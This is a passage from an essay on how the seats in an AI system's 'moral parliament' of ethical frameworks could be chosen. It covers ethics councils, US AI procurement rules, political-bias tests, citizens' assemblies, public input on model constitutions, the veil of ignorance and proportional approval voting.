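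Metzinger accused companies and politicians of "ethics-washing", meaning that they organised ethical debates to delay or replace regulation. The guidelines were voluntary, but the EU later legislated. In June 2019 the same group recommended that Europe govern AI according to risk, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some forms of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires many AI systems to disclose that they are not human. These provisions brought back three of the four red lines in some form, but the Act doesn't cover military uses.

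Metzinger's side could try again because elected legislators had the final say. People who lose a dispute over the seats in an AI company's moral parliament may not get another chance unless the company or the law provides one.

### Two members leave a president's council

A government can also change a council's members after the council has started work. President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001, with Leon Kass, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, as chairman. The council voted 10 to 7 in July 2002 for a four-year moratorium on cloning human embryos for medical research, according to BioWorld.

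On 27 February 2004, the White House dropped the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May from the President's bioethics council. Both had been among the seven members who wanted the research to go ahead, as Reason's *Prez Stacks Bioethics Council Further* pointed out. The White House replaced them with Benjamin Carson, a neurosurgeon, and two political philosophers, Diana Schaub and Peter Lawler.

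Blackburn said she had lost her place for speaking in favour of the research. The American Society for Cell Biology, which she had once led, objected to her removal. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist, organised a letter protesting the dismissals and the choice of replacements. Blackburn and Janet Rowley, a biologist still on the council, then published a critique that accused Kass of distorting scientific facts for a political cause, according to California Healthline's *Two Scientists Say President’s Council on Bioethics Skews Research for Political Reasons*.

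The White House told the Los Angeles Times, in *Bush Dismisses Members From Bioethics Council*, that both members' terms had expired in January. Kass gave American Medical News (2004) a different reason, saying the council was moving from reproduction and genetics to neuroscience, where Carson would be more useful. He denied that Blackburn's opinions had played any part, and told Zorich (2004), in *A Bush Bioethics Brawl*, that the council was "diverse by design".

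The White House was free to replace the two members because their terms had expired, but that doesn't explain why it chose to. Kass's reason fits the appointment of a neurosurgeon reasonably well. It is less convincing for two political philosophers, and it doesn't explain why an ethicist had to leave. This doesn't prove that the White House acted because of the 2002 vote, but its reasons would have been easier to believe if it had also replaced someone from the majority.

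The change wasn't needed to win a similar vote. If everyone else kept the same opinion, the minority would fall from seven to five, and the moratorium would pass by 10 to 8 if all three newcomers opposed it, or by 13 to 5 if they all supported it. Losing Blackburn's knowledge of cell biology, which helped her challenge the council's factual claims, may have mattered more than losing her vote. Similarly, the new lawyer on Zohny's second panel seems to have mattered more for what she told the others than for her own vote.

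Barack Obama replaced the whole council with a new commission in 2009. A president who can appoint and replace a panel's members, or abolish the panel, has more control over it than any member does. An AI company would have the same control over its personas, and could change them each time it released a model. It could give a reason as harmless as Kass's, such as users now asking fewer questions about the topics a persona knows best. A persona can't complain to a newspaper as Blackburn did, so outsiders would notice a change only if the company published each list of members.

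### The government as a customer

More recent disputes concern the values inside AI models, which have no members to dismiss. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, includes admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

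Trump gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. This is a plain error if the user wanted historical accuracy. But the order's definition of DEI also covers concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, whose importance is politically disputed. Conservatives who see these ideas as a partisan programme may think the order corrects an existing bias, while their opponents may think it introduces a new one.

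The order allows developers to build in ideological judgements if users ask for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user writes anything. A company with a moral parliament could perhaps comply by publishing its frameworks and the seats each one holds.

Officials could also use that list to find things to object to. Clatterbuck's public health parliament includes Redress, a worldview concerned with past injustices. A persona for Redress would probably refer to systemic racism, so a company hoping to sell its system to federal hospitals would have a reason to leave Redress out. If the company used the same parliament for all its customers, none of them would have Redress in their system. The government would have influenced the admission rule without ordering anyone to change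 it.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), by Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order. Its version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI". It gives agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement rules. They must ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and provide a way for users to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests.

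The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, found these principles hard to turn into a contract. Its draft clause of March 2026 again named DEI as a dogma that AI systems may not favour, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). A contractor that broke the rules could have to pay for removing its system. GSA revised the draft in June, but Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still objected, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

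GSA issued a milder clause in late September and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the new clause dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and most mentions of the principles. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time.

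Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in an interview that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political pressure, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. The Pentagon kept closer to the original order. On 20 October it issued model contract language for both principles, which its branches can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

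Critics have also accused the administration of ignoring its own standard. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a complaint by civil society groups, including Hickok's own, that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was neither objective nor neutral. The groups cited responses that claimed a "white genocide" in South Africa and cast doubt on the death toll of the Holocaust. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok welcomes the aim of unbiased AI but objects that vendors evaluate their own models and that the new terms may not cover many existing contracts. Her objections therefore largely concern who decides whether a model is neutral, which is separate from the deeper question of whether any model can be neutral.

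### Testing for even-handedness

Developers have published their own tests of political bias. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model checked the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias.

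The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If one in 1,000 answers were about politics, a bias rate of 0.01% across all answers would mean that 10% of the political answers were biased.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested chatbots with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair approached the same topic from opposing political sides, and a Claude model judged whether the answers were equally helpful and thorough. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

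Newer models have since replaced the models tested, but the test still shows how much the results depend on the choice of measure. Anthropic also counted how often an answer acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, though the two had almost the same score for even-handedness. A model can score well on even-handedness by writing equally one-sided essays for both parties.

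Vought gives paired political prompts as an example of tests agencies may ask about, so this method could help determine which models the government buys. It works best when a dispute has two recognised sides. In effect, it gives American liberals and conservatives one seat each and checks that the model treats them equally. A model could score 100% without considering fish suffering or Confucian duties to parents. The tests also measure how a model discusses politics, which may be a poor guide to how it would allocate a ventilator.

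### The developers' own documents

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to spread its confidence across different ethical views instead of adopting one framework. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political subjects and not volunteer its own opinions. A few prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, apply regardless of any arguments against them.

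This resembles a moral parliament in which credence determines the seats and some rights are not subject to a vote. But Anthropic gives no list of frameworks and no numbers, so a Kantian can't object to having too few seats. This makes the constitution harder to both attack and check than a parliament with a published membership. Pachl could show that SAP was represented three times only because the Commission had published the names.

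OpenAI's equivalent is the *Model Spec*. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view and, on disputed subjects, to describe the significant positions fairly, giving each attention in proportion to its support and relevance. It still tells them to say clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

Weighting members "in proportion to their support" could mean weighting them by evidence or by number of followers. In the fish farm case, weighting by the evidence as the designers saw it would give Fish Welfare ten times as much attention as weighting by the poll.

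Staff at each company wrote these documents and decided what to do with other people's comments. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. Both companies have run experiments in which members of the public commented on a model's principles or helped write them. Outside experts can greatly improve a document, but if the company chooses them and can ignore their advice, they have less power than the smallest delegation in Bostrom's parliament, which has votes to trade.

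### Gaming a known rule

A company could try to avoid these disputes by announcing a fixed weighting rule and applying it mechanically. Seth Baum argues that such a rule would give people new reasons to interfere. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, takes the three decisions from his earlier work and asks how someone could rig each one. His examples are deliberately stark:

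| Decision | What designers could do | What others could do once the rules are set |
|---|---|---|
| Whose views count | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| How to find out their views | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| How to combine the views | Gerrymander | (Baum treats all such changes as design) |

Designers can get the result they want without doing anything obviously unfair, because several rules for each decision are ethically defensible. They can work out which rule produces that result and then give the respectable argument for it. In the fish farm case, a designer who wants the joint rule on pens and stunning can set the seats by credence and cite moral uncertainty, while one who wants to keep the current methods can use the poll and cite democracy. An observer who sees only the stated reason can't tell whether it was the real one, which was also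 the difficulty with Kass's explanation for replacing Blackburn.

Baum compares a biased system of this kind to a sham election, which authoritarian governments hold to look legitimate. Metzinger makes a similar complaint about ethics-washing, though a sham parliament could do more harm than a sham debate because it would also make decisions.

People outside the company could also influence the count. Suppose the fish farm region has a million adults, and the designers set the seats with an online poll that anyone can join. The first 1,000 replies match the earlier figures, with 530 people for People First and 470 for River Care and Fish Welfare together. An animal charity could give the joint rule a majority of the replies by recruiting only 61 more supporters. With a perfectly representative sample, more than 30,000 people would have to change their minds. Random sampling would stop groups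 from changing the result by recruiting supporters to answer the poll, but they could still persuade, mislead or frighten the public.

Surveys of experts are open to the same pressure. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, consequentialism needed 64 more exclusive supporters to overtake virtue ethics, and about 5,900 of the philosophers invited didn't complete the survey. Nobody had much reason to campaign when the results mainly interested other philosophers. If the next survey decided the seats in a widely used AI system's moral parliament, both sides would have a strong reason to get supporters who skipped the last one to take part, and wealthy donors might start paying for professorships.

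If the designers allocated seats according to their own credences, lobbyists would need to persuade only a few people. Keeping the allocation rule secret would make it harder for outsiders to game, but would also prevent them from finding out whether the company had already gamed it.

Baum considers much worse possibilities for very powerful AI systems. He imagines one country building an advanced AI to follow the values of everyone alive, while a second spends its money on weapons. The second country could impose its values on the AI by killing the first country's population. Baum admits that such an attack may seem abhorrent, but he worries that a government might prefer it to an AI with values it hated. Past killings have already affected any count of living people. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight to nature and future generations, and that their views would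 have many more supporters today if colonisers had not killed so many Indigenous people.

These scenarios are speculative, and Baum acknowledges that the few systems built on combined values so far are mostly for research. He therefore recommends watching how the technology develops and preparing countermeasures. He also suggests combining society's values with a separate ethical standard, which would limit the damage if someone rigs how those values are counted. The designers would have to choose that standard, and groups would then have a reason to fight over that choice instead.

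Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that changes the combined values in the direction the person wants, and he doesn't think all of it is bad. Teaching ethics counts, as does the campaign for women's suffrage, which changed whose views mattered. The votes of an all-male electorate couldn't show whether that campaign was an abuse or an improvement, because the dispute was about who should vote. The same problem would arise if the animal charity recruited its 61 supporters. River Care could call this encouraging people to take part and People First could call it rigging the poll, and the poll results couldn't settle which was right.

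## How could the public or a voting rule choose the seats?

The poll that an animal charity could swing with 61 recruits was especially easy to rig because it was open to anyone. Organisers can consult the public more carefully by drawing citizens by lot and giving them time to think, or by asking a balanced sample which principles an AI system should follow. They can also have people choose before they know how the choice will affect them, or count votes in a way that stops a bare majority from taking every seat.

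### Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who meet to learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers choose the members partly at random, which is called sortition. Two Irish assemblies led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021).

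Organisers usually begin by inviting thousands of randomly chosen people. Some groups, such as graduates, tend to be overrepresented in the pool of volunteers who accept. The organisers therefore set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and draw a panel that meets all of them.

Quotas make the panel resemble the population, but they give volunteers unequal chances of a place. Flanigan and colleagues compared two selection programs on ten real pools. In one pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so an equal draw would have given each a 6.4% chance. A widely used older program gave some volunteers a chance of 0.03% or less. The researchers' own program raises the lowest chance as far as the quotas allow, and in that pool everyone had at least a 2.6% chance.

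A citizens' assembly on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to attend, and a weighted draw filled the 40 places.

| Group | People | With a university-level education | At 8 to 10 on a political scale where 10 is far right |
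|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Offered to attend | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Attended | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The draw reduced the volunteers' bias towards graduates, but the organisers could correct only for things they had asked about. The volunteers were 2.5% of the people invited, and people willing to spend four days discussing AI may think differently about ethics from the other 97.5%. I think this is the most serious weakness of sortition for filling a moral parliament. To correct for it, the organisers would need quotas for moral views, which would require the very list of views that they wanted the assembly to produce.

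Chance also affects the makeup of a randomly drawn panel. In the fish farm region, where People First has 53% support and Fish Welfare 2%, a random panel of 40 would have no Fish Welfare supporters about 45% of the time ($0.98^{40}$), and People First supporters would hold fewer than half the seats about 30% of the time. With 150 members, these figures fall to about 5% and 20%.

A large survey can therefore count opinions better and more cheaply than an assembly, but assembly members can change their minds after hearing the arguments. The Swiss members spent their first day learning about AI, then chose priorities and wrote 20 proposals, including one for a federal AI office. An assembly on seats could spend its first weekend hearing from advocates of each framework and applying the frameworks to cases such as the last ventilator. It could then decide which frameworks to admit and leave a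 survey to determine how many seats each one gets. Whoever picked the advocates would strongly influence the result.

The assembly might also refuse to fill the seats. The Swiss members wrote that they did not support AI making decisions in their place, and an assembly asked to fill a moral parliament could reasonably say the same. Organisers who want an honest result should offer refusal as an option.

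Assemblies on AI have mostly been limited to giving advice. A jury of 24 people in Ireland made 25 recommendations on AI in healthcare (The Irish Times, *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, 2025). About 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, some of them concerning AI. The Commission said only that these would "inform" its work (The Brussels Times, *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy in call to close political gaps*).

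The political theorist Hélène Landemore wants a much more powerful assembly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) argues that an assembly representing humanity's diversity, and independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow the development of dangerous systems. She has also argued for replacing elected politicians with citizens chosen by lot. *Can We Save Democracy?*, The Nation's review of her latest book, objects that this would rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". The objection has less force for an AI company's parliament than for a country's, because users have no vote to lose. The company would still not have to accept an assembly's list unless a contract or a law required it to.

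### Public input on a model's principles

Some developers train their models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares possible answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested what would happen if members of the public supplied the principles.

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.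 The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

To find statements with broad support, software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. It then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree with } s \mid \text{group A}) \times P(\text{agree with } s \mid \text{group B})$$

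A statement that 90% of one group and 50% of the other agreed with would score only 0.45. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, mainly to make training more likely to work. They merged similar statements because, as with split frameworks, an idea could otherwise count more just because several people had submitted it.

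*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. A statement needed more than a bare majority, with at least 72.3% agreement in both groups, but this protects only minorities that the software recognises as groups. If 14% of each group rejected a statement and everyone else accepted it, the score would be $0.86^2 \approx 0.74$, and the statement would pass.

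The larger problem for a moral parliament is that the method favours consensus. In the fish farm region, nearly everyone might agree that the farms should not poison the river, so that principle would pass. A principle requiring the farms to stun every fish would fail, because People First's supporters reject it. The method could help designers write a short list of rights that no vote can override, but it leaves out the contested views that a parliament exists to represent. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which delegates in a moral parliament are supposed to do by bargaining.

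The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model on all nine social categories in a standard test, and did about as well in mathematics and language. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows each principle.

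According to its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to its own constitution. The 1,002 participants had no say in which of their principles the company kept.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries judge answers instead of writing principles. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant read five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

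The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Their disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training used data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the document. After an internal review, the company adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". The reviewers considered risks such as mass political manipulation, which participants had little reason to think about because they judged one conversation at a time. Those risks are a fair reason to hesitate over a popular proposal, but OpenAI didn't ask participants whether its final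 proposals matched what they had meant. It was also less willing to change the document's highest-ranking rules. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public input.

A company could run the same exercise with the case of the last ventilator, but it could not infer from the rankings which frameworks to seat. Someone who prefers to leave the woman of 70 on her ventilator may be a Kantian, may accept the Islamic maxim about equal harms, or may just feel sorry for her. In both projects, the developer also chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to adopt. This may not matter if a company only wants advice, but it matters a great deal if the company wants to claim that the public chose the frameworks.

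### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

People consulted about seats may vote for the framework that benefits them. A 40-year-old may prefer one that gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, while a 70-year-old may prefer one that forbids doctors to take a ventilator away. Neither could favour their own age group if they had to choose before learning their age. Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment of this kind, in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their place in it.

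Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, turned the idea into a game about harvesting trees. Each participant joined a group of four whose members had fields with very different numbers of trees, and chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. The assistant could either collect trees for the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. Participants in the control condition knew their own field when they chose, while those in the veil condition learned it only afterwards.

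The researchers recruited 2,508 participants online across the five studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who understood the instructions. The other three players were computer programs, but only participants in the fourth study knew this beforehand.

| Study | What was distinctive | People recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
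| 3 | Real-time video game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | no significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 2.6. For example, if half of the people who knew their field had chosen that principle, 72% of those behind the veil would have chosen it. The first study's odds ratio of 9.3 is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the larger studies give more reliable estimates.

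Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would keep their choices. After the round, they gave each participant a new random field and asked them to choose a principle again. Some who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field, which gave them a selfish reason to switch. Of these, in the second study, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% in the control condition. The veil didn't similarly increase support for the principle of collecting as many trees as possible, which only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept when they had a selfish reason to switch.

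The researchers argue that the veil works by making people think about fairness. Among participants behind the veil in the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices, while attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just picked the principle that helps "the players who are most disadvantaged" is likely to mention fairness whatever their original motive.

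In the fifth study, the veil had no significant effect on participants' choices when they saw charts of the results with no description in words. When participants did read a description, the phrase "most disadvantaged" may have influenced their view of which option a decent person ought to pick. Names such as "Fish Welfare" and "People First" could influence voters in the same way, so whoever words the ballot has some power over the result.

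People who don't know their own position won't necessarily choose to help the worst-off. Suppose the four fields yield 2, 6, 10 and 14 trees, and the AI can add either four trees to the poorest field or eight to the richest. For someone who could end up with any of the fields, the first option gives an average of 9 trees and a worst case of 6, while the second gives an average of 10 and a worst case of 2. Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose the better worst case, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the higher average. Weidinger and colleagues found more support for Rawls in their game, but they offered only these two principles, and hybrids that guarantee a minimum and then maximise the total have done well in other experiments.

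Using the veil to choose frameworks is harder, because the experiments hid people's fields but not their moral beliefs. Someone certain that eating pork is forbidden would vote for No Pork whether they expected to be a shopper or a pig farmer. Rawls's veil also hides people's moral and religious convictions, but someone who forgot those would have little basis for choosing between No Pork and Human Welfare. They could still choose rules for dividing seats between frameworks, because they would want fair treatment for whichever view they turned out to hold.

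The organisers would also have to decide whether a person behind the veil could turn out to be a fish, which settles whether fish have standing before anyone chooses anything. When every individual in the fish farm region counted equally, the fish got 80 of the 100 seats. A person who might turn out to be any of those individuals would have an 80% chance of being a trout, and would probably want the farms to stun the trout. If the veil covers only humans, that person no longer has this reason to want stunning.

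### Proportional voting over frameworks

Suppose 100 people have to fill four seats, and each can approve any number of frameworks from a list of six. Fifty-two of them approve A1, A2, A3 and A4, which could be four versions of utilitarianism. Another 26 approve only B, and the remaining 22 approve only C.

Under plain approval voting, the four frameworks with the most approvals win. A1 to A4 have 52 approvals each, so they take all the seats, and the other 48 people get no framework they approve of. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposes a minimum standard, called justified representation, that rules this out. With $n$ voters and $k$ seats, if a group of at least $n/k$ voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them must approve a winner.

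In the example, the threshold is $n/k = 100/4 = 25$. B's 26 supporters meet it, so at least one of them must have an approved framework in the parliament. They approve only B, so B must get a seat. C's 22 supporters are too few to guarantee it one. Aziz and colleagues note that their proofs also work with a slightly lower threshold, the Droop quota, which would be 21 here. C would then have to get a seat too.

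Justified representation is a weak requirement. A parliament of A1, B, C and a framework that nobody approves would satisfy it, although the 52 would have no more seats than the 22. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) sets out a stronger standard, under which a group twice as large as $n/k$ that agrees on at least two candidates must get at least two seats.

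Since 52 is more than 50, *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* would entitle the supporters of A1 to A4 to two of the four seats.

Proportional approval voting meets both standards. The Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed it in the 19th century. Each voter contributes one point for the first winning framework they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. A voter with $m$ approved frameworks among the winners therefore contributes

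$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$$

and the set of winners with the highest total gets the seats. There are 15 ways to choose four frameworks from six, but the same 52 people approve every A, so only four kinds of parliament need checking.

| Seats | From the 52 | From the 26 | From the 22 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | 52 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 108.3 | 0 | 0 | 108.3 |
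| A1, A2, A3, B | 52 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 95.3 | 26 | 0 | 121.3 |
| A1, A2, A3, C | 52 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 95.3 | 0 | 22 | 117.3 |
| A1, A2, B, C | 52 × (1 + 1/2) = 78 | 26 | 22 | 126 |

The winners are A1, A2, B and C. A third seat for the largest group would add only 52/3, or about 17 points, while a seat for C adds 22. The largest group gets half the seats, and the other two groups get a quarter each. A1 and A2 are tied with A3 and A4 on the ballots, so the organisers need a way to break the tie.

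The rule also limits how many seats a theory can gain by splitting into versions. If the 52 had listed 20 versions of utilitarianism and approved them all, they would still have only two seats. If they had listed just one version, they could have filled only one seat, so a designer should let a single framework hold several seats. The 52 would then get two seats however many versions they listed, provided they approved all of them.

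Finding the winners can take a computer a very long time when there are many candidates, but a moral parliament would have few. Choosing 12 frameworks from a list of 20 gives 125,970 possibilities, which a laptop can check quickly. Aziz and colleagues also show that anyone can efficiently check whether a result provides justified representation, so critics wouldn't have to trust the company's count.

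Voters can still gain by hiding some of their approvals. Suppose 100 people have two seats to fill. Forty approve both X and Y, 35 approve only X, and 25 approve only Z. If everyone votes honestly, X and Z win with 75 + 25 = 100 points, ahead of X and Y with 40 × 1.5 + 35 = 95. If the 40 pretend to approve only Y, X and Y win with 75 points, and the 40 get both frameworks they like. They can do this safely only if they know roughly how everyone else will vote, but a well-funded campaign could find that out from a poll.

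I think a bigger weakness is that the rule depends on the list of candidates. It divides seats fairly among the options on the ballot, but someone has to choose those options, and a voter can't approve Ubuntu if nobody has nominated it.

### Letting people describe their own views

Instead of choosing from a fixed list, people could describe their moral views in their own words. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for turning many such descriptions into a few representative statements. A language model predicts how much each participant would agree with any statement, and writes new statements that a group of participants might share. To choose $k$ statements for $n$ participants, an algorithm looks for a statement that $n/k$ of them would rate highly, assigns it to that group, and repeats the search with those who remain.

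The aim is a stricter form of justified representation. Each of the $k$ statements must represent an equal share of the $n$ participants. There must also be no group of $n/k$ participants who all rate their assigned statements below some level but would all rate the same alternative at or above that level.

The researchers tried this on abortion policy. Their software condensed the answers of 100 US residents into five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to get the highest average rating. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

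GPT-4o did nearly as well with a simpler method, in which the researchers gave it all the answers and asked for five statements. Of the same people, 78 gave one of the top two ratings. The new method did better on the test it was designed for. The largest group with a shared complaint against its five statements had five members, compared with nine for the simpler method, and a violation would have required 20.

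*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the method to statements of different lengths. In one example, nine of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite. A summary that gives each side equal space satisfies the basic form of justified representation for such summaries, but it misleads readers about how common the opinions are. Under the paper's stricter standard, the nine get nine tenths of the space. Similarly, justified representation works as a rule for admitting frameworks to a parliament, because it gives B a seat, but designers still need a rule for weighting them.

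A company could use this method to write its personas. Participants would explain what they think doctors should do with the last ventilator and why. Each of the five resulting statements would then become the instructions for a delegate with 20 seats. These delegates would represent views that people actually hold, including mixtures that have no textbook name. But they might be able to handle only the subject the participants discussed. A statement about ventilators would give a delegate little guidance on fish farms, whereas a utilitarian delegate could address both. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's biases could also affect which views it finds and how well it expresses them.

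### Popular views can still be mistaken

All of these procedures measure which views people endorse, and those views may be false. The procedures therefore suit a parliament meant to represent people, but not one meant to hedge against moral error. Fish Welfare, with 2% support, would do badly under all of them. Even under proportional voting, justified representation would guarantee it a seat only if the parliament had at least 50 seats, because its two supporters in every 100 voters form a large enough group only when $n/k$ is two or less.

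The designers who gave Fish Welfare 20% credence may be wrong. An assembly might also support it more if members had time to hear the evidence about animal pain before voting. But the vote would show that the evidence had persuaded the members, and a skilful but misleading advocate could have persuaded them too.

### Checks after the seats are filled

Every selection procedure will make some mistakes, so it helps to be able to find and correct them. A company could start by publishing its reasons for admitting or refusing each framework and for the number of seats it gave. If it cites a poll to give one framework few seats and an expert's credence to give another many, critics can ask why it changed standards. Its reasons are more credible if it announces the rule before seeing the results, because it then has less chance to pick a rule that suits it. It also helps to release the data, as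 Huang and colleagues did with their participants' anonymised votes, so that anyone can see which principles would have passed with a different cut-off.

Fish and colleagues suggest letting people overrule the software. Participants would vote on the final statements alongside statements that other participants had written. The organisers would adopt the final set only if no group of $n/k$ people shared an alternative they preferred. In the example with 100 people and four seats, 25 people who agreed on a missing framework could send the list back, but a neglected minority of ten could not.

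Smaller groups need a right of appeal that doesn't depend on how many members they have. Someone might argue that a persona misrepresents their tradition, that two frameworks are duplicates, or that a decision rested on a legal risk that the language model made up, as such models sometimes do. The appeal panel could correct the fault and rerun the debate, preferably many times, to see whether the decision changes. Fish and future people can't appeal, so others would need permission to appeal for them.

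If a system made a million decisions a year and one in 1,000 led to an appeal, the panel would get about 20 cases a week. Each case might concern only one patient or one fish farm. But if the same persona is at fault in many cases, the panel has a reason to change that persona, and perhaps the seats.

The panel also needs some independence. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts but can only make recommendations on general policy. A panel with the same powers over a moral parliament could reverse a decision to take away one patient's ventilator, but it could only recommend changes to the membership that led to that decision.

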